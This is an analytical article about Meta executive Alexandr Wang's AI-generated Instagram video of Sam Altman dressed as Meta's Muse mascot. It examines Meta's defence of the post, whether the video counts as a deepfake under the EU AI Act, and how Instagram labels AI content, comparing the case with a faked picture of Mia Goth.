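# Alexandr Wang's deepfake video of Sam Altman

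## The video, the people in it and Meta's defence

In early November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a short AI-generated video on Instagram, which Meta owns. It shows Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, one of Meta's main competitors, joining a video call dressed as the furry mascot of Muse, Meta's AI agent. Altman never made that call. The video is a deepfake, which means an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Meta defended the post on the grounds that it was labelled as made or altered by AI, and that Altman had already made his face and voice available for AI-generated content.

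Nearly everything known about the episode comes from one article, which the American technology site The Verge published on 17 November under the headline "Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram". A day later, Punto Informatico's *Alexandr Wang di Meta pubblica un deepfake di Sam Altman* retold the story for Italian readers, but it cites The Verge as its source and so doesn't independently confirm the account.

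### The call

The video shows a call between Wang, Meta founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Altman, and Jolly, the Muse mascot. The joke is that Altman joins in a furry hooded suit, with his face painted to look like Jolly's. Punto Informatico likens him to a guest who realises too late that he is at the wrong party. Wang captioned the video "When the homies meet about openai product strategy".

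Punto Informatico takes this as a dig at the race to build AI agents, with a nod to Muse's recent success. It could also be a more pointed joke about OpenAI copying Meta, since the video puts Altman in a Jolly suit under a caption about OpenAI's product strategy. On 29 September, three weeks after Meta launched Muse, OpenAI unveiled agents called Dots, with optional colourful characters that wear berets, bow ties and glasses, as Sataua reported in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse* (2026). This second reading is an inference from the dates and the costume, and the suggestion of copying may well be unfair, because OpenAI told Fortune, Sataua's magazine, that its characters drew partly on Codex Pets, an earlier OpenAI feature. On either reading the joke is at Altman's expense and to Muse's advantage. Punto Informatico says outright that Wang shared the clip to promote Muse.

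### Muse and Jolly

On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, an AI agent, which is a program that carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, Meta promises a product that "actually does the work". People write to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, lists jobs ranging from sending an email or booking a trip to planning a year's exercise or setting up a business. Meta told users that Muse could open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for them. At launch, only adults in the United States could use it. The app is free, and Meta connects it to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse personal AI*.

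Zuckerberg had already made the case for personal agents in August, in a 6,500-word essay predicting that everyone would have a capable one working for them around the clock. Muse had 2.8 million downloads in the United States and Canada in its first 12 days, compared with 1.3 million for OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in its first 12 days. The figures come from the data firm Sensor Tower and are cited in *Meta AI主管Alexandr Wang：为何我要做Muse*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. When Wang posted the video, Meta therefore had a success to boast about in a market where people had recently thought it was behind.

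Jolly arrived a little after the agent. Sataua describes a fuzzy, customisable character with rosy cheeks. *People Are Already Lusting After Meta's New AI Assistant Muse* (Landymore, 2026) less kindly describes it as something between a Labubu, a collectable toy monster, and a bean-shaped contestant from the video game Fall Guys. Meta did not answer Fortune's questions about the design.

A mascot like Jolly may make people more willing to trust Muse. Users can give Muse access to their inbox, calendar and means of payment, although it shows them the total of a purchase for approval before it pays. Many people are reluctant to give that access. In a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72% of respondents said they would not share their card details. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Fortune that consumers may infer from a cute and friendly character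 that the agent behind it is safe and trustworthy before they have used it much. Ed Zitron, a publicist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the mascots "entirely marketing". Joseph also compared launching a character to launching a celebrity, and Wang did spend September putting Jolly into pictures with famous people.

### Wang's posts

Wang co-founded Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. He came to Meta in 2025 through a deal that 赵 values at $14.3 billion, and became its chief AI officer. Commentators at the time thought the price was excessive. He later answered them, mostly on X, by pointing to the success of Muse.

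Business Insider counted more than 300 posts by Wang on X in the little over two weeks after the launch on 8 September, according to 凤凰网's *Meta首席AI官连发300条推文，为Muse造势并嘲讽对手* (2026), a summary of its report published on the Chinese news portal on 24 September. More than 100 of the posts came within five days. Each post usually drew at least tens of thousands of views. Nearly all concerned Muse, and most were memes. Wang also shared praise from other technology executives, cheered users who said the agent had saved them money, and advertised new partnerships with companies such as Shopify and PayPal.

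He also declared that Muse had crushed "Insect", which Business Insider explained was a reference to Instinct, a rival invitation-only agent popular among Silicon Valley engineers and investors. He mocked the logos of OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, for supposedly resembling a part of the human body. Jokes of this kind between companies are common in the industry, but they seldom come from an executive of Wang's rank, or in such numbers.

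Altman had already appeared in the campaign. In September, Wang edited a well-known photograph with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, in which Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, leave a gap in a chain of joined hands. He put the mascot, Jolly, in the gap, holding a hand of each. NDTV's *Meta AI Boss Posts Edited Altman-Dario Pic With PM Modi* (2026) reported that Wang then deleted the picture. The November video went further by turning Altman himself into Jolly.

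Altman was not the only real person in these memes. Landymore describes an AI-generated picture in which the singer Adam Levine sends excited messages about an image of Jolly's backside, modelled on notorious messages he had really sent. Another picture put Jolly in bed with two men, based on a scene in the film *Challengers*. In The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot*, Jarrod Jones says only that the two men "kind of look like" the film's actors, so it is less certain that this picture used real people's likenesses. By November, Wang had a habit of using recognisable people as props for Jolly, and the Altman clip continued it in video.

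Nick Braund, founder of the communications agency Words+Pixels, told Business Insider that Wang was trying to make Muse part of meme culture by staying as far as possible from corporate language. Braund said Wang's public relations felt like "anti-PR". Wang seems to have liked the idea. When someone praised his social media team, he replied that he wrote the posts himself and let nothing corporate near his "tweet cannon". Punto Informatico reports that he calls conventional communications people "corposlops". In October he said that ideas for Muse memes had distracted him during company meetings, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang says he was distracted by meme ideas* (2026).

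It is unclear whether this was Wang's own campaign or Meta's. Dellinger (2026), in *Don't Believe His Lies*, wrote that the spread of the mascot "seems to be a personal project" of Wang's, and Wang's account of writing every post himself supports this. Other facts suggest that the campaign was Meta's. Dina found in *Meta’s AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000* (2026) that when Wang dared users in September to save $1,000 with Muse, many of the replies came from Meta staff. Other Meta employees posted suggestive Jolly memes too, according to The A.V. Club, and Spotify and GitHub announced their connections to Muse with Jolly pictures. Both could be true, since a senior executive can write his own jokes without a communications department and still be advertising his employer's product. Wang's informality is weak evidence that the Altman video was a private joke, because its subject was Muse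 and Meta's spokesperson later defended it.

The September posts that Business Insider counted were on X, and Wang had posted nothing on Threads, Meta's competitor to X, since the launch. But in November he posted the Altman video on Instagram, where Meta writes and enforces the rules. Meta therefore had to judge a post by its own employee that promoted its own product.

The clip probably would not have been news if an ordinary user had posted it. Punto Informatico observes that a few years ago AI content showing a real person drew indignant statements and sometimes legal threats, but that such indignation now gets little attention. Political groups spent millions of dollars on AI-generated attack advertisements before the American midterm elections that same month. Punto Informatico still treats it as unusual for a leading executive to publish an artificial video of a competitor, especially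 on a platform that critics already fault for its handling of AI content.

### Meta's reply

Tracy Clayton, a spokesperson for Meta, told The Verge that Wang's post carried a label marking it as AI content. Clayton also said that Altman had made his own face available for generating content, for instance when OpenAI launched Sora, its social app for AI-generated video, which quickly filled with fake videos of him. Altman's likeness does appear throughout the launch video for Sora 2, the model behind the app, and PC Gamer's *Apparently the most popular clip on OpenAI's new AI video app Sora* describes an early favourite among users, a fake surveillance video of Altman stealing graphics cards.

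OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Punto Informatico carries no statement from Altman, and none from Wang about the complaint. Silence does not necessarily mean agreement. A company may ignore a reporter's question because it does not mind the joke, does not want to give a competitor's advertisement more publicity, or is following its lawyers' request to keep quiet.

Set out as an argument, the defence runs as follows:

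1. The post carries an AI label.
2. Altman has made his likeness available for AI-generated content.
3. A video of a real person is acceptable if it carries an AI label and the person has made their likeness available for AI-generated content.
4. Therefore the post is acceptable.

Clayton supplied the first two steps, but the conclusion also needs an unstated third. That step has to join the two conditions, the label and availability, because neither looks sufficient alone. If a label were enough, anyone could post labelled videos of anyone, including people who have never used an AI video app, and Clayton would have had no reason to mention Sora. If availability were enough, the label would not matter. The two conditions also address different complaints, since the label is for viewers who might otherwise take the call for a real one, while availability concerns the person shown, who may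 object to the use of his face even if no viewer is fooled.

Much depends on what "acceptable" means. It could mean only that the post is within Instagram's rules, which is roughly how Punto Informatico summarises Meta's position. Since Meta requires an AI label on videos that show people, the first premise is then nearly enough to support the defence, and Sora is almost irrelevant. But Clayton mentioned Sora, which suggests that Meta was also answering a charge of unfairness to Altman. Following Instagram's rules would not settle that charge or whether the post was lawful. Clayton took no position on its lawfulness in the reported remarks.

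The third premise is also very broad, because it sets no conditions on who posts the video, why they post it, or what the person in it appears to do. It would cover a labelled clip in which a realistic Altman, in his ordinary clothes, tells ChatGPT's users to switch to Muse. Most people would find that harder to excuse than a man in a furry suit. A defender of Wang could narrow the premise by adding that the video must be an obvious joke, and this might be a better defence than the one Meta gave. But it would be a different defence, because it would rest on what viewers can see for themselves, with the label as a precaution, and Clayton's reported remarks don't include that argument.

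Clayton's point, as reported, is that Altman had made his likeness "available". He had done so on his own company's Sora app, where the cameo feature let other people generate videos with his likeness. Wang posted on a competitor's platform to promote a competitor's agent, and one can accept that Altman made his likeness available on Sora but deny that he did so for this use. Punto Informatico, which paraphrases Clayton's remarks, concludes that for Meta, Altman's consent would already be on file. "Consent" is the Italian site's interpretation, and it is a stronger word than "available" because it concerns what Altman agreed to rather than what he had done.

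### Gaps in the record

Published accounts conflict only on whether the video carried a label. gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026), an apparently machine-written summary that borrows The Verge's headline, says the likeness appeared "without any clear disclosure" that it was synthetic. Punto Informatico reports that there was a label, both in its own voice and as Clayton's first point. Its version is much more credible, because a spokesperson would be taking a foolish risk in citing to a reporter a label that anyone with an Instagram account could look for. It is unclear when the label was added, and whether Wang or Instagram added it. A label that Wang attached when he posted the clip would support Meta's defence better than one that appeared after The Verge began asking questions.

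Punto Informatico dates the post only to the first days of November. It does not name the tool that produced the video or give a figure for views. Wang's posts on X usually drew tens of thousands of views, but that does not show how many people saw this one on Instagram. The article also does not say whether the deepfake Altman speaks. A cloned voice would copy a second part of his likeness, and invented lines could attribute opinions to him that the costume alone does not.

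No outlet has reported whether anyone asked Altman's permission. Of the three real people on the call, only Wang certainly agreed to be there. Zuckerberg, who is Wang's superior, may well have approved, but that hasn't been reported either. Clayton's answer is some evidence that nobody asked Altman. If Altman had agreed to this particular video, a spokesperson would hardly have needed to cite the launch of the Sora app, a year earlier, to show that he had no cause for complaint. This evidence is modest, because press officers often answer quickly and without all the facts, and Altman could have agreed in a private message that Clayton didn't know about.

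## Whether the video counts as a deepfake

The Verge and Punto Informatico both call Wang's video a deepfake, and Clayton doesn't dispute the word in the reported remarks. The word can mean any realistic fake of a real person, or only one that could also pass for real. The difference matters here because Altman's face is realistic but the scene around it is absurd. It seldom matters in other cases, because the deepfakes that worry people most, such as a cloned voice asking for a bank transfer, fit both definitions.

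The video clearly meets the broad definition. That definition needs the word "realistic", because without it an AI-drawn cartoon of Altman would also count, and hardly anyone calls cartoons deepfakes.

The narrow use is harder to apply. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines it in detail. That definition is a useful test for the video whether or not the Act governs Wang's post.

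### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(60) of the Act defines a "deep fake", spelled as two words. Meding and Sorge's *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) divides the definition into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. AI has generated or manipulated the content.
2. The content is an image, audio or video. Text does not count.
3. It "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events".
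4. It "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

The Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Recital 134, in the Act's preamble, adds that the resemblance should be "appreciable".

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, points out that scholars disagree about how far the definition reaches. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* of 20 July 2026 offer some help, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

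The Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include any person or thing that "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", so a realistic video of an invented person can be a deepfake. The think tank interface, commenting on a draft that lacked the word "plausibly", concluded that any scene that could hypothetically be real would need a clear label. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the alliance of Europe's advertising self-regulators regretted that the guidelines extend the concept "beyond the wording of the AI Act". This dispute hardly affects Wang's video, because Altman is a real person.

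### Altman, Jolly and the call

Wang's post was an AI-generated video, so it meets the first two conditions. The Commission judges resemblance by comparing distinctive features, and it looks for a high level of similarity. The hood and face paint hide some of Altman's features, but the joke depends on viewers recognising him, and journalists evidently did.

Jolly, a talking mascot, makes the video harder to classify. The Commission excludes creatures unknown to biology when they have no potential to mislead. Its examples of content that is not a deepfake include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and a cheese advertisement in which mice argue in human language. Jolly is much like the mice, and a call among four such mascots would fall outside the definition.

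Still, one impossible participant doesn't make the whole call impossible. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to turn the guidelines into working instructions when three of them classified 500 social media posts. They judged whether a post was realistic by its dominant character, not by individual elements. Three of the four participants in Wang's video are real men, and a man could wear a furry suit on a real call. A company could also add an animated mascot to a genuine video call. The video therefore probably meets the third condition, which leaves the question of whether it would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

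### What has to look authentic

The Commission distinguishes authenticity from truthfulness. Authenticity concerns where the content came from and how someone made it, including whether real people took part and what they did. Truthfulness concerns whether the content represents the facts correctly. Content can count as a deepfake if it falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the past year's results. The avatar falsely appears authentic because the executive did not give the speech, even if the results are accurate and the executive approved every word.

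It is less clear what has to look authentic in Wang's video. One possible reading is that the whole scene must be able to pass for real. The definition refers to "content", and the Commission wants that content assessed as a whole, including its message, its setting and what its audience expects. If the audience doesn't expect authenticity, the content may not falsely appear authentic. Wang's followers had seen weeks of Jolly memes, and few people would believe that OpenAI's chief executive discusses product strategy with Meta while dressed as Meta's mascot. On this reading, the video is probably not a deepfake, and neither are the arguing mice. The reading also fits the rules' purpose of reducing deception, impersonation and fraud, and it avoids applying a serious term to every obvious joke.

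Alternatively, one could ask only whether Altman appears to have taken part. A viewer can recognise the scene as a joke and still wrongly believe that he did. Chief executives sometimes appear in comic videos, and Altman could have put on a suit and filmed a sketch with Wang and Zuckerberg. A viewer can tell from the absurdity that nobody is really planning OpenAI's products on the call, but not whether Altman was there. Nobody could make a similar mistake about the mice, because talking mice don't exist.

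The second reading has better support. The Commission explicitly includes "the involvement of real human beings" in authenticity. It also treats digital replicas of actors as likely to mislead a film's audience, even though the audience knows the story is fiction. Article 50(4) of the Act, which requires disclosure of deepfakes, also supports this reading because it has a special rule for deepfakes in evidently satirical works. If an evident joke could never be a deepfake, that rule would apply to very little.

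On the first reading, the rule could still have some use, because an evidently satirical programme may include a clip that looks genuine on its own. But the Commission's own example of a satirical deepfake is an AI-manipulated image that puts a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his decisions. That example doesn't fit this defence, because the scene as a whole is also an obvious joke.

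The Commission's choice of audience also favours calling the video a deepfake. The Commission asks whether content could mislead any part of the foreseeable audience, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI, not whether it would mislead the "average" viewer. Wang need not have meant to fool anyone. A public Instagram post by a well-known executive can easily reach people who have never heard of Jolly. However, no published account reports a viewer who thought Altman had really worn the suit, so this is a judgement about what people could believe.

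It makes more sense to judge the video as it would look without its label. Meta could object that a labelled video doesn't falsely appear authentic, but if a label took a video out of the definition, labelling a deepfake would end the duty to label it. Rijsbosch and colleagues also disregarded visible AI notices when deciding which posts were deepfakes, because counting them would have confused whether a post needed a label with whether it had one. They found no guidance from the Commission on this point.

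### An actor, a caricature and a false statement

On 18 November, the day after The Verge published its article, a new trailer appeared for *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's film about Altman's dismissal from OpenAI and return to it in 2023. Andrew Garfield plays Altman. *New ‘Artificial’ Trailer Gives Us Our First Real Look at Ike Barinholtz* (Gil, 2026) describes the trailer's Altman as a "disinterested villain" who admits he is willing to lie for the greater good and plays *Candy Crush* while someone reminds him of OpenAI's mission.

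Garfield's portrayal of Altman is much less flattering than showing him in a furry suit, but it isn't a deepfake in either sense of the word, because viewers see Garfield, and he really gave the performance. If the producers used AI to replace his face with Altman's, the same scenes would become deepfakes. Whether something is a deepfake therefore depends on how its makers produced the likeness, and has little to do with how badly it treats the person.

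The Act doesn't cover a hand-drawn caricature because no AI is involved. It probably doesn't cover an AI-drawn one either, since the Commission excludes an AI-generated cartoon based on an existing image of a historical event. A caricaturist usually exaggerates the face, and anyone can tell that no camera recorded the drawing, but Wang's video exaggerates the situation and keeps a realistic face under the paint. If Wang had shown Altman in the same cartoon style as Jolly, the joke would have worked about as well, and there would have been a much stronger case that the video was not a deepfake.

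Suppose a video shows a realistic Altman sitting at a desk in his usual clothes and announcing that OpenAI is withdrawing its agents. This is a deepfake under every definition, because both the announcement and his delivery of it are false. If the words instead came from a memo that Altman really wrote, and only the video were artificial, the content would be truthful but not authentic. The video would still be a deepfake, like the avatar of the chief executive. Wang's video resembles this second case in one respect, because viewers could falsely believe that Altman performed in it without believing anything false about OpenAI's strategy.

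The two readings of "authentic" give the same result for the film, the caricature and the false announcement, and different results only for Wang's video. The video is a deepfake in the broad sense and probably under the Act's definition too, although a court that considered only the scene as a whole could decide otherwise.

### What follows if it is one

Meeting the definition doesn't make a video illegal. Under Article 50(4), in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a "deployer" who makes a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. That copy predates the Omnibus, but the Commission described the same duty in its guidelines after the EU adopted the amendments. People must be able to notice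 the disclosure without special tools or extra steps, no later than when they first see the content.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, three months before Wang's post. The Omnibus postponed only certain obligations under Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), explains that AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the separate requirement to put machine-readable marks in their output. This extension did not cover the visible disclosure of deepfakes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

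The deployer of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work can disclose in a way that doesn't spoil its display or enjoyment. Wang has a reasonable claim to this lighter form of disclosure. The Commission counts a work as satirical if it uses humour to criticise targets such as business or public figures, and the costume and caption fit that description. The video's promotion of Muse weakens his claim, because the Commission excludes content that is recognisably and exclusively commercial, though it accepts that some advertisements are evidently creative or fictional. But the video also mocked a competitor, so it wasn't exclusively commercial.

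The lighter form still requires the deployer to give notice and changes only how they do so. It is much weaker than the parody defence in American law, which can defeat a claim altogether. Wang may not have needed the lighter form, since his post reportedly carried a label anyway.

Neither the definition of a deepfake nor the duty to disclose one depends on whether Altman consented. Elsewhere in the Act, the text from Osborne Clarke shows that the Omnibus banned certain AI systems and uses that produce realistic sexual imagery of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, but it added no similar test to the definition of a deepfake. For disclosure, the relevant part of Meta's defence is therefore the label, not Altman's use of Sora.

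Consent can matter under other laws. The Commission notes that deepfake makers must still respect data protection law and people's rights over their image and voice, and that a label doesn't excuse misleading advertising. A company could therefore disclose a deepfake properly and still have no right to publish it.

No source establishes that the AI Act governs this post. The Commission says the duty can apply to a deployer outside the EU who foresees that people in the EU will see the content, including someone who posts a deepfake on the globally accessible internet. A public Instagram post could fit that description. But personal activity is exempt, and it is unclear whether Wang was posting for himself or for Meta. If he was acting under Meta's instructions and control, Meta would be the deployer. Published accounts don't identify who generated the video or report any finding by a European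 regulator.

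## Meta's labelling rule and what a label tells viewers

Meta's first defence of Wang's video was that it carried an AI label. That is almost certainly true, and it matters because Instagram's rules required one. But the rule doesn't cover still images and depends heavily on the honesty of the people who post.

### What people must disclose

The duty to disclose is a single sentence in a long policy about false information. Meta's *Misinformation*, one of the company's Community Standards, requires people to use its AI disclosure tool when a post meets three conditions:

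1. The post is "organic", which means that it is not a paid advertisement.
2. It contains photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio.
3. Someone created or altered that video or audio digitally.

A post is "organic" if nobody paid to distribute it, even if it promotes a product. Wang's clip promoted Muse, but nobody has reported that he or Meta paid to run it as an advertisement, so the ordinary rule applied. Meta has separate rules for paid advertisements. It labels advertising images that AI tools created or significantly edited, and it requires advertisers to disclose AI content in advertisements about social issues, elections or politics.

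Meta's help page for users gives examples of content that needs a label: a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market, a recording of two people talking, a song with AI-generated vocals, and a short video with a realistic AI voiceover. A cartoon-style video of a landscape doesn't need one. A picture of a person riding a bull doesn't either, because the requirement doesn't apply to images. The help page is slightly softer than the Community Standard, since it says Meta "may require" a label where the standard requires disclosure.

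Meta's wording covers generated or digitally altered videos that look real, whether or not they show people. A generated clip of an empty street would need a label if it looked like camera footage. Punto Informatico describes the rule more narrowly, as covering videos that show people. Meta's wording also covers digital alteration without AI, even though the label on the post is "AI info".

Wang's video falls under this rule more clearly than it falls under the EU's definition of a deepfake. A post needs only to contain photorealistic video, so Jolly's presence makes no difference, and nobody has to decide whether the whole scene could pass for a genuine call. Meta acknowledges in the same standard that people often say false things harmlessly, as satire or as a joke ("My husband just won Husband of the Year"), but it doesn't exempt them from the duty to disclose. Wang therefore had to label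 the clip however obvious the joke was. He didn't have to show that Altman had agreed to it, because the disclosure rule contains no condition about the people in a video.

### How a label reaches a post

The labels go back to a video of President Joe Biden that a Facebook user posted in May 2023. It used real footage of Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, with one moment looped to make it look indecent. The case went to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the Board agreed that the clip didn't break the policy on manipulated media, because it wasn't altered with AI, but recommended in February 2024 that Meta label misleading AI-altered media rather than remove it. Meta began labelling a wider range of content in May 2024. The labels read "Made with AI" at first. Instagram already exempted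 images from the duty to disclose.

Meta can now label a post without any action by the person who shares it. Many AI tools put a signal in the metadata of the files they produce, which is information stored with a file that viewers don't normally see. When Meta's systems find a signal showing that AI created the content, they put "AI info" on the post. If the signal shows only that AI modified it, Meta puts the information in the post's options menu, where a viewer has to look for it. The distinction is sensible because a photo editor that uses AI to resize a picture or correct its colour can also leave a signal, and otherwise that picture would carry the same notice as a wholly invented one. Meta may also automatically label content made with its own AI tools, or put a visible watermark on it.

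At least until recently, Meta could automatically detect and label only still images, according to the Oversight Board's March decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). Video and audio got the ordinary label only if the person posting disclosed the AI content or if the matter reached Meta's policy staff. Meta required people to disclose AI content in video but not in images.

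The Board also described two stronger labels, which Meta reserves for content that could seriously mislead the public.

| Label | What the content must be | How the label gets there |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Content with a signal of AI use, or content that the poster has disclosed | Automatically for still images; through the poster's disclosure for video and audio |
| High Risk | Digitally created or altered content with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on a matter of public importance | Meta's policy staff add it after human review |
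| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that AI created or altered the content | Meta's policy staff add it after human review |

Wang's clip needed only the first, because a joke about OpenAI's product strategy could mislead somebody but probably doesn't pose a particularly high risk to the public.

If Meta's detection systems still had the same limits in November as in March, Wang or someone else using his account most likely labelled the post. The label could have been automatic if he made the clip with one of Meta's own tools, but no published account establishes that he did. Meta's staff could also have added it afterwards, but Instagram instructed people in 2024 to label such content before sharing it.

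Platforms also differ in how prominently they show AI labels. YouTube puts its label on the video itself for Shorts, its brief vertical clips, and directly below the player for longer videos. If the content is animated or unrealistic, the label appears only in the expanded description. In May 2026 YouTube began introducing automatic detection of AI content that creators fail to disclose. If the label on Wang's clip was the one Meta uses for content created with AI, viewers could presumably see the "AI info" notice without opening a menu.

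### When nobody adds one

Meta warns that it may penalise people who fail to disclose. It told the Oversight Board that in practice it applies penalties only after repeated failures and only when a case reaches its specialised staff. It may then limit the distribution of the person's content or temporarily suspend some account features. The Board found that Meta had a great deal of discretion over penalties and that users couldn't learn the criteria from the published policy.

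Disclosure has little downside for an honest poster. Meta doesn't reduce a post's reach or remove it from recommendations because it carries one of these labels. People who try to reshare the post may see a pop-up notice, which could deter a few of them. Wang's joke worked just as well with a label on it. Someone who wants viewers to believe an invented event is real has far more to lose by disclosing, and runs only a small risk of a penalty for not doing so.

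The case the Board decided in March shows how this works in practice. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page presenting itself as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, with overlaid text describing it as live footage of the Israeli city of Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers, and the post drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times in total, but Meta's systems never prioritised it for human review. An automated classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never examined it because they had too many other items to check. Meanwhile, Agence France-Presse had identified a nearly identical video as false.

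After the Board took up the case, Meta's policy staff reviewed the video and decided against a label because too much time had passed for one to be relevant. The Board disagreed and ruled that the post should have carried the High Risk AI label. It noted that a person running a fake news page would never have disclosed the use of AI, since that would have revealed the deception. When the Board asked about the accounts behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three of them for breaking other rules, which also removed the video.

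The Board's criticism also applies to the ordinary label, though war footage is far more serious than a man in a furry suit. A system that relies mostly on posters to disclose will label content from people who have nothing to hide and miss much of the content that viewers most need to be warned about. Wang's compliance is therefore poor evidence that the system works well. He is a senior employee who posted under his own name with no apparent wish to fool anyone, which makes him one of the easiest people for the system to handle.

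Meta has trouble labelling even content from its own tools. It sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that publishes a technical standard for recording a file's origin and edits. The Board cites an audit in which only a portion of the images and videos generated by Meta's AI tools carried this record and received proper labels. This is more troubling than failing to catch another company's output, because Meta controls both the tool that makes the file and the platform that displays it. Other tools may attach no such record, and users can easily remove it before posting.

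The Board asked Meta to write a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content, explain its penalties, attach provenance records and invisible watermarks to everything its AI tools create, and invest in better detection of video and audio. Some members also wanted Meta to reduce the reach of high-risk deceptive content, because they thought a label alone was not enough in a war. In August 2026, Meta still had the disclosure requirement in its *Misinformation* standard, where it still warned of penalties without giving the criteria for them.

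### Still images and the picture of Mia Goth

A month before The Verge wrote about Altman, it reported on another AI fake on Instagram. On 6 October 2026 the British actress Mia Goth filed for divorce from the actor Shia LaBeouf. Within days the Instagram account @miagoth_ posted an AI-faked picture of her in a T-shirt with the words "My ex is my biggest fan". Goth doesn't use social media.

The account, which described itself as a fan page, had a blue verification badge and more than a million followers, according to Stern (2026), in *Mia Goth's Rep Slams Instagram Over Viral AI-Generated Photo*. The A.V. Club's *Mia Goth would like to know why Instagram allows AI Mia Goth* reports that hundreds of thousands of people interacted with the post, and that the celebrity magazines *People* and *OK!* ran headlines inspired by it. Bryant (2026), in *Mia Goth Calls Out Instagram for Allowing AI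 Images of Her*, writes that several news outlets treated the picture as an apparent statement by Goth about LaBeouf, and thinks the badge made this mistake more likely. The A.V. Club blames Meta's decision some years ago to sell verification. The badge once suggested that Instagram had checked a celebrity's identity, but it can now appear on a page run by an admirer or by somebody hoping to profit from the resemblance.

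Goth's representatives told the website Just Jared that she wasn't on Instagram, and on 13 October one of them, Christine Tripicchio, gave The Verge a longer statement. She said Goth's team had made "multiple complaints" asking Instagram to remove the account, which kept posting "counterfeit, AI images" of the actress. She found it disconcerting that a fan page could qualify for a blue badge, and "incomprehensible" that Instagram put the spread of forged images ahead of protecting a public figure's likeness. The complaints were about the account and a series of its pictures, including the famous one of the T-shirt.

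By that morning the account had disappeared or lost its content. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed that the company had removed it for breaking its terms, according to AsiaOne's *Mia Goth criticises Meta after AI-manipulated image falsely show her mocking Shia* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Mia Goth's Viral 'My Ex Is My Biggest Fan' Photo Was AI* (2026) specifies that the violation was impersonation. It isn't clear when Goth's team first complained, so we can't tell how long Meta took to act, or whether it acted because of the complaints or the publicity.

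Punto Informatico reports that the picture carried no AI label. Meta's rule didn't require one because it was a still image. Meta could still have labelled it if its systems had found a signal in the file, so either the file contained no signal, perhaps because someone had removed it, or the systems missed it. Meta's stronger labels can cover photorealistic images, but only on matters of public importance, and an actress's feelings about her former husband would probably not qualify. Meta eventually removed the account under a rule against impersonation, which would have applied equally to a forgery made without AI.

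The picture of Goth was much more likely to deceive viewers than Wang's video. A newly separated celebrity might well wear such a T-shirt, and the post came from an account with her name and a badge. Wang's video showed an absurd scene and came from a man known for such jokes. Yet Meta required a label only for Wang's video, because its rule depends on whether the content is a video or a still image, regardless of how believable it is.

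The exemption for images has some justification. People alter photographs constantly, and a duty to disclose every digital change to a realistic picture would cover enormous numbers of harmless posts. Viewers would soon stop noticing a label that appeared on half the pictures in their feed. Meta may also consider disclosure by the poster less necessary for images because it can detect some AI images automatically, but removing metadata is easy for anyone who means to deceive. The concern about too many labels could justify a narrower exemption. Meta could leave ordinary retouching alone and still require disclosure when AI produces a realistic picture of an identifiable person doing something they never did. The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes covers images as well as video.

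Even such a rule might not have stopped the picture of Goth, since a page that repeatedly posted fakes might well have ignored it. But her representatives could have complained about the missing label, which would have been simpler than showing that a self-described fan page was impersonating her. A label might also have warned a reporter at *People* or *OK!* before the headline was published.

Other celebrities have the same problem as Goth. 404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* describes accounts of AI-generated women that posted fake pictures of the women in bed with the basketball player LeBron James, the actor Dwayne Johnson and Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, to send viewers to a site selling nude images. 404 Media writes that the accounts broke Instagram's policy by not disclosing that the pictures were AI-generated. This seems to conflict with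 Meta's exemption for images, though 404 Media may have meant a different rule. If a publication that follows Instagram closely can read the rule this way, ordinary users probably also expect it to cover pictures. Moon (2026), *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*, reports that Meta briefly let people generate AI images of anyone with a public Instagram account, then withdrew the feature in July.

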